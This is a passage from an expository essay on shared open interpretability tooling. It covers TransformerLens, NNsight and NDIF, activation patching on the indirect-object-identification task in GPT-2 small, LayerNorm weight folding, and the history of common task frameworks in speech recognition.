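# Shared open tooling as common infrastructure for interpretability research

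## What interpretability researchers share, and what a common task is

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. The developers of a language model choose its design and training data, but the training process sets the millions or billions of numbers the model computes with, and nobody can tell what any of those numbers is for just by looking at them. Researchers have to record what the parts of the model compute, then change those parts and see what happens to the output.

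Much of this work now relies on a few shared resources. TransformerLens and NNsight are code libraries that give access to a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs experiments remotely on models too large for most laboratories to host. Gemma Scope is a published set of small, trained analysis networks, and Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can browse what such networks detect. Several benchmarks build on these resources. Speech recognition and computer vision advanced quickly once researchers had shared datasets and public contests to work on. How much shared tools can speed up interpretability in the same way depends on what those contests supplied and on what an interpretability experiment consists of.

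### Reading and changing a model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave a description of this process that much later work borrows. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both parts read the current vector, compute something from it, and add the result back in:

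$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{old}} + y$$

where $y$ is whatever the part has just computed. The running total is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, and since it does no computing of its own, Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Higher scores mean higher probabilities.

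An attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, and each head copies information from one token's residual stream to another's. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers study very often, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

Activations are the numbers that a part of the network computes for a given input, whereas parameters stay fixed once training ends. Reading an activation means saving a copy of it while the model runs. Intervening means overwriting it partway through and letting the run continue from the new value. Reading can show that the model contains some piece of information, but showing that the model uses it takes an intervention. For example, in *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the", set three neurons in one layer to 10, and get an output with the opposite meaning, such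 as "lie".

Researchers who overwrite an activation have to choose a replacement value. Setting it to zero switches the component off, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may rely on the component's usual average. Many researchers therefore substitute that average. Others use activation patching, which copies in the activation from a run on a different input.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for the model's behavior on a task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking how closely its behavior matches the full model's. They call this closeness the circuit's faithfulness.

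A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, and researchers hope that a person can state what it means.

A transcoder is a sparse network trained to predict a component's output from its input. Researchers can therefore replace the component with it and follow the computation through its features.

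### Mary, John and GPT-2 small

Several of the shared tools and benchmarks use the same small test problem, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it with sentences of this kind: "When Mary and John went to the office, John gave a snack to". The next word should be "Mary". Against each such sentence they set a second one with the same grammar and three unrelated names, along the lines of "When Alice and Bob went to the office, Carol gave a snack to", which has no single right answer. Take a head's activation from the second sentence and patch it into the run on the first. If the model's lead for "Mary" shrinks, that head was carrying information that mattered. (Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching, which changes a head's influence along chosen routes only.)

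They measured the lead as a logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times ($e^{3.56}$) as likely as the wrong one.

The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Most of it follows a simple procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Some heads detect the repeated "John". Others stop the "name mover" heads from attending to "John", and the name movers copy "Mary" to the output. Backup heads take over the copying only when an experimenter knocks out the name movers, so the structure researchers find depends on which heads they have switched off. The circuit does the task well, but it failed the hardest test of completeness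 that Wang and colleagues devised.

IOI is convenient because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and researchers can check new results against earlier findings, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains. A TransformerLens tutorial uses it to teach beginners. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) still runs it on GPT-2 small, and *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which is about evaluating interpretability research, includes it among its replication tasks.

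Interpretability researchers share a problem, but they have less in common than that suggests. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* puts the same model's accuracy on the same task at roughly 80%. Both figures are probably correct. The first requires only that "Mary" outscore "John", while the second presumably requires that "Mary" outscore every other word. But a reader who saw the two figures in separate papers could easily think they conflict.

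The solution to the IOI task is also public. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit, including the types of head and the positions of some of them, but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic (Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley). An AI agent that reports this circuit may be recalling it rather than discovering it, so IOI is a poor test of such agents, though it remains a good teaching example.

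### How speech recognition got its referee

In a common task framework, researchers all work on the same defined problem with the same public data, and a neutral referee scores their results. The linguist Mark Liberman describes the framework's origin in *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the researcher who led IBM's work on speech, and in the lecture *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (2015).

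The history of the common task begins with a funding collapse. John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the team that built the transistor, chaired a committee whose 1966 report ended most American funding for machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter that did similar damage to speech recognition. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody learned anything solid from them. He wrote that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment." He also accused researchers of using glamour and deceit to attract funding.

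Jelinek's group at IBM answered him by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test sets, with a score that a computer calculated. They also wanted to share dictionaries and parallel texts with outsiders, partly because these were expensive to make alone. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech recognition program at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and turned IBM's in-house practice into a contest between research groups. According to Liberman, the organizers first published a detailed task definition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the scoring software and released it at the start. Participants got training data and practice test data, but NIST held back the final test data for periodic evaluations. When the results came out, participants had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to each other.

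Many researchers hated it and said they felt they were back in kindergarten. They came to accept it, partly because public scoring software let them test their own ideas whenever they liked. Liberman says people who had objected to two tests a year began testing themselves every hour. Groups without DARPA funding also took part. Liberman credits the method with lowering barriers to entry, creating a community with shared assumptions, and giving funders evidence of gradual progress in years when there was no product to show. Speech recognition became usable through a great many small improvements.

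He also compares presentations at two conferences. At a 1983 conference on applied language processing, none of the 34 used a published dataset or a formal metric. At the main computational linguistics conference of 2010, all 274 used published data and published evaluation methods. The conferences are different, so the comparison is loose, but a shift from none to all leaves little doubt about the direction of change.

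### Why the parts have to come together

The statistician David Donoho later retold this history for other statisticians and reduced the framework to three ingredients. The first is a public training dataset in which every example comes with its correct label. The second is a set of enrolled competitors, who all try to infer a rule for predicting the labels. The third is a referee, who automatically scores each submitted rule on test data the competitors have never seen. The test data is hidden because competitors who could see it would, deliberately or not, fit their methods to it.

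This recipe requires known right answers. People can easily label a photograph of a cat, but nobody has a set of right answers about the inner workings of a language model such as GPT-2. One workaround is to build artificial test cases whose answers are known. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, describes a contest on methods for finding patient subgroups in drug trials, which drew more than 100 competitors. The organizers generated synthetic data, so they knew the true subgroups. Similarly, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* takes some of its tasks from InterpBench, a benchmark of transformers whose computations are known. However, a method may do well on artificial models and badly on natural ones.

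In a 2023 essay, Donoho also widens the framework. He argues that fast-moving fields have reached "frictionless reproducibility", in which a researcher can rerun and modify someone else's experiment within minutes, and that this requires data sharing, code sharing and competitive challenges together. Most of the argument concerns what goes wrong when one is missing. With data and challenges but no shared code, as in the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings, people learn who won but cannot build on the winning method. With code and challenges but no shared data, as in much clinical research, researchers have no common dataset on which to compare methods. Where data and code are shared without a challenge, everything may be reproducible, but the community has no defined task and no shared measure to improve.

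That last combination is the relevant one for interpretability. Liberman's example from medicine is a large shared collection of Alzheimer's brain-imaging data, which he thought lacked well-defined versions of the dataset, an evaluation metric and focused workshops.

Donoho also insists that open-source software is only part of what is needed, because rerunning an experiment means reconstructing its whole computing environment. Figures from another field support this. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a replication analysis in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows were reproduced.

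A tool can become the standard before anyone has shown that it gives better answers. Donoho gives the example of Seurat, a software package for analyzing gene activity in single cells. Over a few meetings, one of his collaborators went from wondering whether to trust Seurat to insisting that no one would take their data seriously without it. Donoho studied some competing packages and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was easy to adopt and drew attractive plots, "almost divorced from other considerations."

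Donoho holds that these practices are responsible for the recent progress in AI, and that other learning methods could have succeeded in deep learning's place. This can't be tested directly. He also estimates in the same essay that the world's computing budget has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress is due to these practices. The narrower claim, that a field without a defined task and a score has trouble telling whether it is advancing, needs much less support.

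### Hooks, notebooks and Garcon

Early interpretability research on transformers had little of this. Researchers usually used hooks, a feature of PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. To use a hook, a researcher writes a small function and attaches it to part of the model. Whenever that part runs, PyTorch passes its activation to the function, which can save or replace it. The truth-to-lie experiment above takes about six lines of such code, including one that removes the hook afterwards. If that line is left out, the intervention carries over into the next run without an error message.

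Six lines of code are easy to write, but Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe researchers writing such code anew for each experiment and tying it to one implementation of one model. This is mostly untidy when the model is small, but if the model is spread over many processors, an outside group has to duplicate the entire setup before it can repeat the experiment.

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the internal system Anthropic built to solve this problem for itself. The system loads a model of any size onto a server and lets researchers connect to it from an ordinary notebook. It names places inside the model, called probe points (hook points in the open libraries). A researcher attaches a function to a probe point, and the server works out which processor holds the relevant numbers. The function runs on the server, so a researcher who wants only the ten inputs, out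 of millions, that most activate each neuron doesn't have to download everything else.

Garcon was about 1,000 lines of code on top of Anthropic's existing infrastructure. It was meant for models too big for one machine, but the team came to use it for essentially all their interpretability work, even on small models. They valued having the same interface everywhere, and because the server already had the model loaded, they didn't have to wait as long for the first plot of a new experiment. Outsiders could read about Garcon but couldn't run it, because it was tied to Anthropic's own model code. Elhage and colleagues offered to talk to anyone building something similar. Neel Nanda, one of those colleagues, later left Anthropic, grew frustrated with the tools available outside, and wrote TransformerLens on the same pattern.

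Open tools have since removed much of that friction, but researchers have been slower to agree on how to judge results. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) finds that different methods still use incompatible metrics and that papers often report carefully selected examples. These problems persist even though the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), now offers a standardized way to score some methods.

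Four questions follow from this history, and they apply to every library, service, dataset and website in turn:

1. What does it save a newcomer? Lower barriers to entry were among the first benefits that Liberman saw at DARPA, and they are what Anthropic's researchers had in Garcon and independent researchers lacked.
2. What does it make standard? This covers models, file formats and habits of analysis, including any that spread, as Seurat did, mainly because they were easy.
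3. Does it let researchers compare two results? Using the same library, or even the same task, is not enough if one group counts 99.3% where another counts 80%.
4. Does anything in it score results? If so, it matters who does the scoring, and whether the people being scored can see the answers beforehand.

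## TransformerLens: one interface to many language models

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens while doing independent research. Daniel Filan, introducing a podcast interview with Nanda, places this period between his jobs at Anthropic and DeepMind. Excellent open software existed for using or training language models, but Nanda found very little for examining the internals of a trained one. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the code repository to 26 August 2022. Wang and colleagues used an early version, called EasyTransformer, for their work on the IOI circuit.

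Nanda wanted to minimize the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result. He had in mind a user outside the big companies, working with a small model and a free browser-based notebook. He argued that many open problems in interpretability need no more computing power than that, so the lack of tools was needlessly keeping people out.

### Recording and replacing activations

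A researcher loads a model by name, and the library adds a hook point with a fixed name at every intermediate result. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream as it enters the first layer (the count starts at zero), and `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern` holds the sixth layer's attention patterns, which show how much each token attends to each earlier one. Hook points attach to the activations themselves, including those in the middle of a layer. PyTorch's own hooks attach to whole layers, so what they can reach depends on how the programmer divided up the model.

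The shapes of the activations are also predictable. For a ten-token text in GPT-2 small, the residual stream at any depth is a 10-by-768 table of numbers, and one layer's attention patterns form twelve 10-by-10 tables, one per head.

Most work in TransformerLens uses two functions, `run_with_cache` and `run_with_hooks`. `run_with_cache` runs the model on a text and returns the logits and a dictionary of activations, which the researcher looks up by hook name. Saving every activation can take too much memory with a larger model or a long text, so the researcher can choose to save only certain hook points or stop the run early. `run_with_hooks` lets the researcher intervene on the model by supplying the name of a hook point and a small function that takes in the activation and returns a replacement. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda uses it to set part of one attention head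 in the first layer to zero. This raises the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token, from 3.999 to 5.453 on a sentence about language processing.

`run_with_hooks` also detaches the function when the run ends, which prevents the forgotten-hook problem in plain PyTorch unless the function crashes. If it crashes halfway through, it stays attached and keeps altering later runs until someone calls `reset_hooks`.

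Fixed names are most useful when a researcher moves to a second model. Nanda's example is a search for induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. If "Michael Jordan" has appeared once in an article, an induction head helps the model predict "Jordan" after the next "Michael". Nanda feeds the model 50 random tokens, repeats them, and measures how strongly each head attends to the position 49 places back. In GPT-2 small, head 5 of layer 5 scores extremely high. He then runs the same search on DistilGPT-2, a compressed model with half as many layers, by changing only the model's name.

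### A patching experiment, step by step

The same notebook works through activation patching on the IOI task. Here the two sentences differ in a single word:

1. The clean prompt opens with "After John and Mary went to the store," and ends with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", so the next word should be "John". In the corrupted prompt John gives the milk, and the right answer becomes "Mary".
2. The measure is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary", at the last position. Nanda runs the clean prompt with `run_with_cache` and gets 4.276. The corrupted prompt gives −2.738. GPT-2 small gets both right.
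3. He runs the corrupted prompt again, this time with a hook. At one layer and one token position, the hook overwrites the residual stream with the saved value from the clean run.
4. He takes the new logit difference and puts it on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}{d_{\text{clean}} - d_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. The denominator is 4.276 + 2.738 = 7.014. A hypothetical patched logit difference of 2.5 would score (2.5 + 2.738) / 7.014, or about 0.75, and one of −2.0 would score about 0.11. Scores can also fall outside the range of 0 to 1, as with a patched logit difference of 5.0, which would score about 1.10.

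The prompt has 17 positions (fifteen words, a comma and a marker at the start) and the model has 12 layers, so the experiment takes 204 patched runs. Many of the results are certain in advance. Each position in GPT-2 attends only to itself and earlier positions, so at the ten positions before the changed word the two runs are identical at every layer and the score has to be 0. Patching the changed word at the entrance to the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so the score has to be 1. The other results show that in GPT-2 small the information stays at the changed word until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the final position, where the model uses it to predict the name.

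*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as here, shows that they are sufficient to restore the behavior, but not that the model needs them. Testing whether it does requires copying corrupted activations into a clean run. The two tests can give different results, for instance when a backup head produces the behavior after the original activations are corrupted.

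TransformerLens lets researchers measure a patch's effect by either probability or logit difference, and this choice also affects the result. Probability depends exponentially on the logits, so it exaggerates the effect of patches that push the model across a threshold and hides the effect of others. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment that patched MLP outputs at every token to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. The relative effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. The first figure would look like strong evidence that the model does something special at that token, and the second like weak evidence.

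### What the library did to the weights

Until 2026, TransformerLens also altered each model's parameters when loading the model, to simplify the arithmetic without changing the predictions. The main target was LayerNorm, a normalization step that GPT-2 applies every time a layer reads from the residual stream.

LayerNorm takes the residual stream vector $x$, subtracts the mean of its entries, and divides by their standard deviation. Call the result $\hat{x}$. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale $w$ and adds a learned bias $b$. The next operation is always a linear layer, with its own weight matrix $W$ and bias $B$. Writing vectors as rows, the two together compute

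$$(\hat{x} \odot w + b)\,W + B = \hat{x}\,\big(\text{diag}(w)\,W\big) + \big(bW + B\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\text{diag}(w)$ is the matrix with the entries of $w$ on its diagonal. The right-hand side is a single linear layer with weights $W_{\text{eff}} = \text{diag}(w)W$ and bias $B_{\text{eff}} = bW + B$. So the library can compute those two once, when it loads the model, and drop $w$ and $b$ altogether. This is what "folding" LayerNorm means.

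A made-up example with two entries shows that folding leaves the output unchanged. Let $\hat{x} = (1, -1)$, the scale $w = (2, 3)$ and the bias $b = (0.5, 0)$, and let the linear layer have one output, with weights 1 and 4 and bias 1. Without folding, the scale and bias turn $\hat{x}$ into $(2.5, -3)$, and the output is 2.5 − 12 + 1 = −8.5. After folding, the linear layer's weights are 2 and 12 and its bias is 1.5, so the output is 2 − 12 + 1.5 = −8.5.

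Dividing by the standard deviation in LayerNorm isn't linear, so the library has to keep that step. In *further comments*, the project's technical notes, Nanda describes it as by far the most irritating part of LayerNorm. Subtracting the mean is easier to handle. Every layer subtracts the mean before it reads from the residual stream, so the stream's mean never affects anything, and the library removes it by centering every matrix that writes to the stream.

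A similar step applies to the unembedding, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. It has one column $u_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the logit of token $i$ is $\ell_i = x \cdot u_i$ (leaving out the bias). The library subtracts the average column $\bar{u}$ from all of them. Each logit becomes

$$x \cdot (u_i - \bar{u}) = \ell_i - c, \qquad c = x \cdot \bar{u}$$

and $c$ doesn't depend on $i$, so every logit moves by the same amount. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, and the shift cancels:

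$$\frac{e^{\ell_i - c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j - c}} = \frac{e^{-c}\,e^{\ell_i}}{e^{-c}\sum_j e^{\ell_j}} = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Differences between logits survive too, so the IOI measure is safe. The benefit, according to the library's reference page, *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, is that researchers are less likely to be misled by components that add something to every logit. Such a component looks busy and has no effect on the prediction. (One more default step moves the bias inside each head's value calculation into the layer's output bias. Attention weights sum to one, so that bias contributes the same vector wherever the head attends.)

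Folding can reveal things that were hard to see. GPT-2's unembedding has no bias, but folding in the final LayerNorm's bias gives it one, with an entry for every token. These entries essentially track word frequency. Commas and "the" get about +7, while unusual tokens such as "RandomRedditor" get nearly −4. "John" gets 2.90 and "Mary" 1.60, a gap of 1.30. All else equal, that makes "John" about 3.7 times as likely as "Mary", whatever the sentence says. Nanda estimates that this gap is about a third of the effect of the whole IOI circuit. It doesn't affect the normalized score, because the same 1.30 appears in all three logit differences and cancels, but it can skew a raw difference reported for a few sentences unless the names are balanced.

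These steps ran by default, so people who loaded a model in the ordinary way all worked with the same simplified version. This is convenient for work done entirely within the library. But the steps remove the mean from the residual stream and the learned scale from the vectors that enter each weight matrix, so the activations differ from the original model's even though the predictions match. An analysis tool trained on the original model's activations will therefore get different inputs when used on activations from TransformerLens. Tuned Lens is a package for tracking how a model's prediction develops from layer to layer. According to its tutorial, users have to switch folding off, because Tuned Lens applies the final LayerNorm itself and the scale and bias would otherwise count twice.

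### From rebuilding models to wrapping them

The old design of TransformerLens copied each model's published weights into the library's own transformer implementation, `HookedTransformer`, instead of running the original code of GPT-2 or Llama. `HookedTransformer` had switches for the quirks of each model family. Because every model in the library ran on this one implementation, an analysis written once worked on all of them. But somebody had to reproduce the exact behavior of every new architecture inside TransformerLens, and this burden grew every year. Any small departure from the original could cause wrong results.

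*TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer's 2024 announcement of that version, reported two main complaints about new models. Many people didn't know how to add one, and it was hard to make the library's logits match those of Hugging Face, whose platform and code most researchers use to get open-weight models. Meyer suggested several remedies and thought it very likely that none of them would be the answer, but one of them, a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, turned out to be.

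TransformerLens 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, introduced TransformerBridge as its main feature. The bridge leaves the Hugging Face model unchanged and puts hook points around its parts. For each architecture, a short piece of code called an adapter records which part is the attention, which is the MLP, and so on. This brings TransformerLens closer to NNsight. *nnterp* (2025) had contrasted the two because NNsight wrapped existing models while TransformerLens used custom implementations.

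Larson (2026) reports in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new version supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. Thousands of models on Hugging Face are variants of a few designs, and one adapter covers all the variants of a design, so the model count makes the expansion look larger than it is. A supported model has also not necessarily been tested. The project has a verification suite that compares an adapter's outputs with the original model's, and it publishes a list of the models that have gone through the whole suite. Doubling the number of architectures is still a big improvement, because users kept asking for models the library didn't have. Larson is also working on a tool that would have Claude draft new adapters.

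The defaults changed at the same time. The bridge keeps the original weights, with no folding or centering, so its activations match Hugging Face's. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading restores the old behavior, and the TransformerLens migration guide recommends this for any analysis that relies on the simplified weights. The new default seems better because the activations now agree with those from other tools. But "the residual stream of GPT-2 small in TransformerLens" can now refer to two different sets of activations. Someone who updates the loading line in an old notebook and forgets the extra call will get different activations with the same predictions and no error message.

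Hook names are also changing, though the old ones still work for now. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` has become `blocks.0.hook_in`. In the new documentation, *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`, which were different in the old library. `hook_attn_out` was the vector that the attention layer adds to the residual stream, and `hook_resid_mid` was the residual stream after that addition. This may just be a documentation error, but anyone converting an old patching experiment should check which of the two they are getting.

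Version 3.0 launched without the old option for spreading a model over several processors. Its support for Mamba, a family of language models that aren't transformers, is a rough first attempt, and the verification suite doesn't cover it. `HookedTransformer` keeps working throughout version 3 but is due to be removed in the next major version.

### Who uses it and who maintains it

The best evidence of the library's influence comes from teaching. ARENA, a program in London, trains people who want to do technical work on AI safety. Its interpretability week covers TransformerLens, induction heads and the IOI task. The exercises are public, so many people who never attend also learn from them. Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, has called the library invaluable to the program's creation.

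The ARENA program is small but increasingly hard to get into. It had about 370 applications for its January and February 2026 round. For the next round, in May and June, ARENA reported 571 applications and 26 people who finished. On average, those 26 rated their confidence in identifying circuits at 4.3 out of 10 beforehand and 7.9 afterwards. They estimated that learning the interpretability material on their own would have taken 2.4 weeks instead of one. These are self-assessments, and the estimated time was 3.5 weeks two rounds earlier. ARENA's report doesn't include a reason for the drop. One participant wondered whether ARENA should spend less time on interpretability, given where the industry's priorities were heading.

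The gallery of research on the project's front page lists eight pieces of work, including a method for finding circuits automatically and a study of how a small network learns modular arithmetic. Nanda is an author of five of them, so the gallery is limited evidence of adoption by others. Dependent software is better evidence. In 2025 a supporter of the project counted over 500 public GitHub repositories that rely on the package, some of them from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. depscope's *transformer-lens* page showed about 19,350 downloads a week for version 3.1.0, but automated systems re-download packages all the time, so the number of actual users must be far lower. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls the library a key practical tool for circuit experiments, which seems fair.

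Very few people maintain the library. Joseph Bloom, now at the UK AI Security Institute, did so for a time, according to the website of MATS, a mentoring program he went through. In early 2024 he asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with no research background, to take over. Meyer started part-time that April and within a month had dealt with all of the roughly 30 outstanding code contributions, which came from about 20 people. He also introduced a rule that only a major new version may break existing code. Before that, a project written for version 1.0 might not run on version 1.17, a serious problem for anyone trying to repeat a published experiment. Meyer trimmed the library as well, by moving its new code for sparse autoencoders to a separate package, SAELens.

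Work on the bridge depended on a public appeal for money on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. The 2025 request was for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have covered Meyer's work for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested the application, funded the two months himself. He declared a conflict of interest because he had created the library and some of his own projects stood to benefit. According to a later update, full-time development had funding until the end of the year.

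Meyer then needed to step back. Jonah Larson, a former colleague who had begun contributing in the fall of 2025, became primary maintainer in February 2026 and finished the release. The handover went well, partly because Meyer remained available to answer questions. But hundreds of projects were relying on a rewrite that was funded a few months at a time, and finishing it depended on Meyer knowing someone willing to take over.

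### How much of a common task this is

The models in TransformerLens are its closest equivalent to the shared data in a common task. Two researchers who load GPT-2 small with the same settings get the same weights under the same names, and either can rerun the other's notebook. Nanda also trained some models especially for study. Twelve of them have one to four layers and come in three types, which differ in whether they have MLPs and what kind. The models with MLPs come in pairs of equal depth that started from the same random weights and saw the same data in the same order, so researchers can attribute differences within a pair to the type of MLP. Each model comes with about 200 snapshots from its training. *eDIF* (2025) points out, though, that researchers have to host the models themselves with TransformerLens and similar libraries, and most lack the hardware to host the largest ones.

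The library's tutorials have more or less made the IOI task its standard problem, though it has no official one. People learn patching on the task and then try new methods on it. When GPT-5 described the IOI circuit in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, it said the list of heads could be found in TransformerLens tutorials, among other places.

Scoring is entirely up to the researcher. The normalized score from the patching experiment is a line of code in a notebook, and people adapt it. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses the same formula but takes the absolute value of the denominator, so that a patch doesn't score higher for making a wrong answer more wrong. This is a sensible fix, but it can change the sign of the score. Suppose a model gets a pair of prompts backwards, with a logit difference of −1 on the clean prompt and +1 on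 the corrupted one. A patch that restores the clean value exactly would score 1 in Nanda's notebook and −1 in the Mamba paper. Researchers could accurately call either result a normalized logit difference. Nobody holds back a set of test prompts, and only the researcher computes the score. The project's verification suite does have a fixed procedure and a known right answer, but it checks whether an adapter reproduces the original model, not whether a circuit found with that adapter is correct.

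## NNsight and NDIF: experiments on large models run remotely

Unlike TransformerLens, NNsight can run the same experiment either on a researcher's own hardware or remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large models loaded for many researchers to share. The library comes from David Bau's group at Northeastern University.

### Which models researchers study

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to measure how far interpretability research lagged behind the best models. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 survey of the field and dropped surveys, tutorials, anything older than 2019, and papers that used only closed, custom or non-transformer models, which left 184. For each paper, they looked up its largest model's score on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of four-option multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional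 subjects. Guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40%.

The gap in size was growing too. In 2019 and 2020, the median open-weight model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the interpretability papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

These figures stop in 2024 and may be out of date. *NDIF*, a poster the team prepared for a 2026 neuroscience meeting, still relies on the same 184 papers.

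The reason for the gap is also uncertain. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that researchers kept using weak models after much better open ones came out, and suggest that engineering and infrastructure were holding them back. That is probably part of the reason, but people also choose GPT-2 small because they can check their results against years of earlier work on it. The same pattern would also be expected if Nanda is right that many open problems don't need a large model. Counting which models appear in papers can't separate these explanations.

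A parameter usually takes up two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 GB of GPU memory, or two high-end 80 GB cards. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB, spread over several machines, and the researcher's code has to handle a model split across them. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, NDIF's director, Bau (2024), put the practical limit for most academics at about 100 billion parameters.

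### Turning an experiment into a graph

With NNsight, the researcher writes an intervention as ordinary PyTorch code inside a block called a tracing context. In the published design, NNsight records this code as an intervention graph instead of running it immediately. The graph can be stored, sent to another computer and run later with the model.

A model's own computation is already a graph. It consists of values (such as the residual stream after some layer) and operations (such as the next layer's attention), with arrows showing which operation uses or produces which value. The researcher's code becomes a second, much smaller graph of the same kind, and two sorts of arrow join it to the first. A getter takes a value from the model to one of the researcher's operations. A setter takes a value that the researcher's code has produced and passes it to one of the model's operations. If $V$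 and $A$ are the model's values and operations, and $V'$ and $A'$ are the researcher's, the sets of getters and setters satisfy

$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, an edit to layer 5 can't use a value from layer 20 of the same run, because that value depends on layer 5. To make such an edit, the researcher has to run the model twice. NNsight can bundle both runs into one request, called a session, so the value from the first run can stay on the server.

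The truth-to-lie experiment on Llama 3.1 8B works like this when a researcher runs it on NDIF:

1. The researcher names the model. NNsight downloads its configuration from Hugging Face and builds an empty copy, with the shape of every part but no weights. A laptop can hold this easily.
2. The researcher opens a tracing context with the prompt "The truth is the" and the setting `remote=True`. One line inside it sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token. These are three of the 14,336 neurons in the MLP of layer 16 (the seventeenth, since the count starts at zero). The edit takes effect just before `down_proj`, the matrix that converts the neurons' values into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. A second line marks the model's output with `.save()`.
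3. NNsight builds the graph. A getter brings in the layer's neuron values, an operation overwrites three of them, and a setter passes the result to `down_proj`. Another getter collects the model's output.
4. When the context closes, NNsight writes the graph out in JSON, a common text format, and sends it to NDIF with the prompt.
5. NDIF attaches hooks to its loaded copy of the model at the places the graph uses, runs the prompt, and removes the hooks. It frees the memory for each intermediate value once nothing else in the graph needs it.
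6. NDIF sends back only what the researcher marked with `.save()`. The researcher's own machine then picks the highest-scoring token, which gives a word such as "lie".

Activation patching takes one line of code. In another example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the researcher runs "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of" side by side. The line copies layer 5's output at the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre", and the model's answer for the Louvre changes from "Paris" to "Rome".

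Removing `remote=True` makes the same code run locally. NDIF's *The Fabric* suggests developing a method on a small local model and then moving it to a large one on the service. However, NNsight keeps the names from each model's original code. The layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama, so an analysis written for one family needs editing before it runs on the other. The nnterp library adds a common set of names on top. Keeping the original names lets NNsight work with any PyTorch network, including image generators, without anyone writing an adapter first.

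The library has since changed how it runs the code. In version 0.8.4, from November 2026, NNsight executes the researcher's lines in step with the model. A line that reads a layer's output gets the actual values once the model reaches that layer, so researchers have to write their edits in the order the model computes. This can cause unexpected problems. For example, NNsight's page for version 0.6.2 warned that an open-ended loop over generated tokens would wait forever for one more token, so any code after the loop in the same block would never run.

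### Many researchers, one copy of the model

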